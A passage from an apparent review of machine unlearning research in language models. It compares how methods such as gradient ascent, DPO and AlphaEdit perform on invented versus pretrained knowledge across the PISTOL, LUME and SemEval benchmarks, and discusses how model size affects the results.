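using a version of ROUGE that counts single words. A perfect result would be 2. A model that hasn't changed scores about 1, and so does one that can no longer answer anything. Li and colleagues plot this score for Llama 2 on the real facts and for Mistral on the contracts. Calculating it from their ROUGE values for all four combinations gives a less tidy picture:

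| Method | Llama 2, real facts | Llama 2, contracts | Mistral, real facts | Mistral, contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| GA+GD | 1.32 | 1.55 | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| GA+KL | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| DPO | 1.09 | 1.68 | 1.40 | 1.06 |
| WISE (editing) | 1.48 | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 1.61 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.07 |

(The other three editing methods scored between 0.89 and 1.17 throughout.)

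Li and colleagues conclude that editing is a strong baseline, especially for pretrained knowledge. This holds for Llama 2, where AlphaEdit and WISE came first and second on the real facts, but on Mistral GA+GD beat both.

The methods ranked differently on the two kinds of fact, and the changes in ranking varied between models. DPO rose from fourth of these six methods to first on Llama 2, but fell from joint second to last on Mistral. Only two large differences appeared in both models. AlphaEdit scored 0.3 to 0.4 higher on the real facts, and gradient ascent ruined both models on the real facts but did fairly well on the contracts.

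Something other than the source of the knowledge may have ruined these models. The real forget set had twice as many questions, which probably meant twice as many updates, and it made up 18% of its data set instead of 5%. The models' initial answers were also perfect for the contracts but not for the real facts, where Llama 2 started with a ROUGE score of 0.82. Gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens to which a model assigns low probability, so it may have done more damage in the real-world setting for that reason alone.

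A method that fails to remove recently taught facts cleanly can still do better on knowledge from pretraining. On Llama 2, AlphaEdit reduced ROUGE on the invented contracts it should have kept from 1.00 to 0.25, but on the real facts it should have kept, ROUGE fell only from 0.82 to 0.69. If AlphaEdit uses general text to choose which directions to protect, that protection wouldn't cover invented contracts. A developer who screened methods on PISTOL alone would have rejected one of the better methods for real facts.

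One of the editing failures had more to do with the number of edits than with the source of the knowledge. ROME, an older method that rewrites a single layer for each fact, ruined Llama 2 when it had to delete 40 real facts. Li and colleagues then had it delete 80 real facts, but joined the questions in groups of five with one refusal per group, so ROME needed only 16 edits. Its score rose to 1.62, slightly above GA+GD's 1.60. Merging works only if the requests arrive together, so it would help less if they came one at a time.

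### Is pretrained knowledge harder to remove?

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, made a closer comparison in models that handle both images and text. They matched real faces with invented people and real landmarks with invented ones, and fine-tuned the models only on the invented half. With the same NPO settings, accuracy during the first pass fell steeply on the fine-tuned knowledge and much more slowly on the pretrained knowledge, in both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods, partly because some methods hardly forgot anything and others badly damaged the model.

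This is the best evidence so far that the source matters. But Chew and colleagues used low-rank adapters both to teach the invented facts and to remove them. Undoing a small, recent change with another change of the same kind may be unusually easy, and fine-tuning all the weights might narrow the gap.

They also offer a theoretical argument. Let $\theta_0$ be the pretrained model, and let $\gamma$ be how far its score on the target knowledge has to fall. If that score can change by at most $K$ per unit of movement in the parameters, the model has to move a distance of at least $\gamma/K$. Chew and colleagues assume that small movements can improve other knowledge at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_0$, and that every movement of length $d$ also carries a penalty of at least $\mu d^2/2$. When $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/2K$, the loss of other knowledge is at least

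$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} > 0.$$

For example, with $\gamma = 2$, $K = 1$, $\mu = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$, the model has to move at least 2 units and loses at least 0.8 points of other knowledge. For fine-tuned knowledge, the minimum loss is zero because the developer can go back to $\theta_0$.

Neither half of the argument transfers easily to the text benchmarks. Going back to $\theta_0$ on TOFU would remove the 180 authors the model should remember along with the twenty in the request. The proof counts no loss of other knowledge only because that loss is measured against the model before fine-tuning. For pretrained knowledge, the assumed penalty applies to movement in every direction, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. AlphaEdit and COP, by contrast, both depend on finding directions in which a model can change without losing much else.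 Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and describe the result as conditional.

Their experiments also show that changing the learning rate can reverse the ranking of two methods. On LLaVA with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU clearly beat GA+KL, which seemed to do nothing. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, GA+KL did much better than RMU. Chew and colleagues therefore tuned each method separately, and GA+GD then came first of nine methods on LLaVA and second on Qwen. MANU, which had beaten GA+GD on an earlier benchmark of invented people, came sixth on LLaVA and fifth on Qwen. The earlier benchmark used one configuration for all methods, so MANU's lower rank could be due to the fairer tuning just as easily as to the real subjects.

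### LUME: invented and real biographies side by side

LUME contains 393 invented short stories, 405 invented biographies with details such as phone and Social Security numbers, and 589 real biographies from Wikipedia. Ramakrishna and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo, a model with public training data, on all of them. The real biographies were already in OLMo's pretraining data, so the model was trained on them at both stages. Researchers can therefore use LUME to compare real with invented content, but not to separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

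Their own tests of four standard methods show little about the difference. Gradient ascent, GA+GD and GA+KL all drove the seven-billion-parameter model's scores to zero at some point on all three kinds of document, including those it should have remembered. NPO's scores were also falling toward zero.

A competition on the same data, described in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025), was more informative. The organisers ran code from 24 teams on documents the teams hadn't seen. For each kind of document, they measured whether the model could still complete the text and answer questions about it, separately for the forget set and the retain set. The table averages these four results, reversing the forget-set scores so that higher is better. A model that forgot either nothing or everything would score about 0.5.

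| Team (7B model) | Invented stories | Invented biographies | Real biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| YNU | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Four of the five teams did better on LUME's invented biographies than on its real ones, by between 0.06 and 0.16. But four of the five did slightly worse on the stories, which are also invented, than on the real biographies. The form of the material is therefore a more likely explanation for the gap between the biographies than whether the people are invented. Ramakrishna and colleagues note that the invented biographies mostly call for short factual answers, whereas the stories and real biographies are ordinary prose.

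The ranking held only roughly. The same three teams were far ahead on all three kinds of document, but AILS-NTUA went from first on the invented biographies to third on the real ones. (It won the competition anyway, largely because it did far better than its nearest rivals at resisting membership inference, which the organisers tested only on real biographies.)

### Small models and small forget sets

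All three settings are limited in scale. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues found that most unlearning experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters and forget sets of fewer than a billion instances. Some forget sets are far smaller. TOFU's largest standard task removes 400 question-answer pairs, and MUSE's largest forget set has 3.3 million tokens.

The models have grown little since then. Chew and colleagues' tests, from October 2026, used models with seven and eight billion parameters. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) used a forget set of about 4,500 examples, varied the stage of fine-tuning at which models were trained on it, and tested models with up to 14 billion parameters. Wang, Guo and colleagues also ran NPO on a model of that size in 2026, but for much larger models they changed only the prompts.

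Size can change the outcome even when everything else stays the same. In the SemEval baselines, the same settings removed too much from the seven-billion-parameter model and too little from the one-billion-parameter model. AILS-NTUA won at both sizes, but ZJUKLAB came second on the larger model and fifth on the smaller one. (Two of the teams ahead of it on the smaller model had dropped out of contention on the larger one, one through a bug and the other because its model lost too much general ability.)

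*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) measured the effect of model size more systematically. Before unlearning, exact recall of the training text grew as $N^{0.269}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, and recall in reworded form grew as $N^{0.111}$. By these formulas, going from one to seven billion parameters raises exact recall by 69% and reworded recall by 24%. After unlearning, the forgetting scores were similar at all sizes, but larger models kept more of their utility.

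That is encouraging for larger models, but we can't assume the trend continues. Exact recall was already close to its maximum at seven billion parameters, so it could hardly rise further even if larger models memorised more. Developers also often quantize large models to make them cheaper to run, and Qiu and colleagues cite evidence that quantization can restore knowledge a model seemed to have lost.
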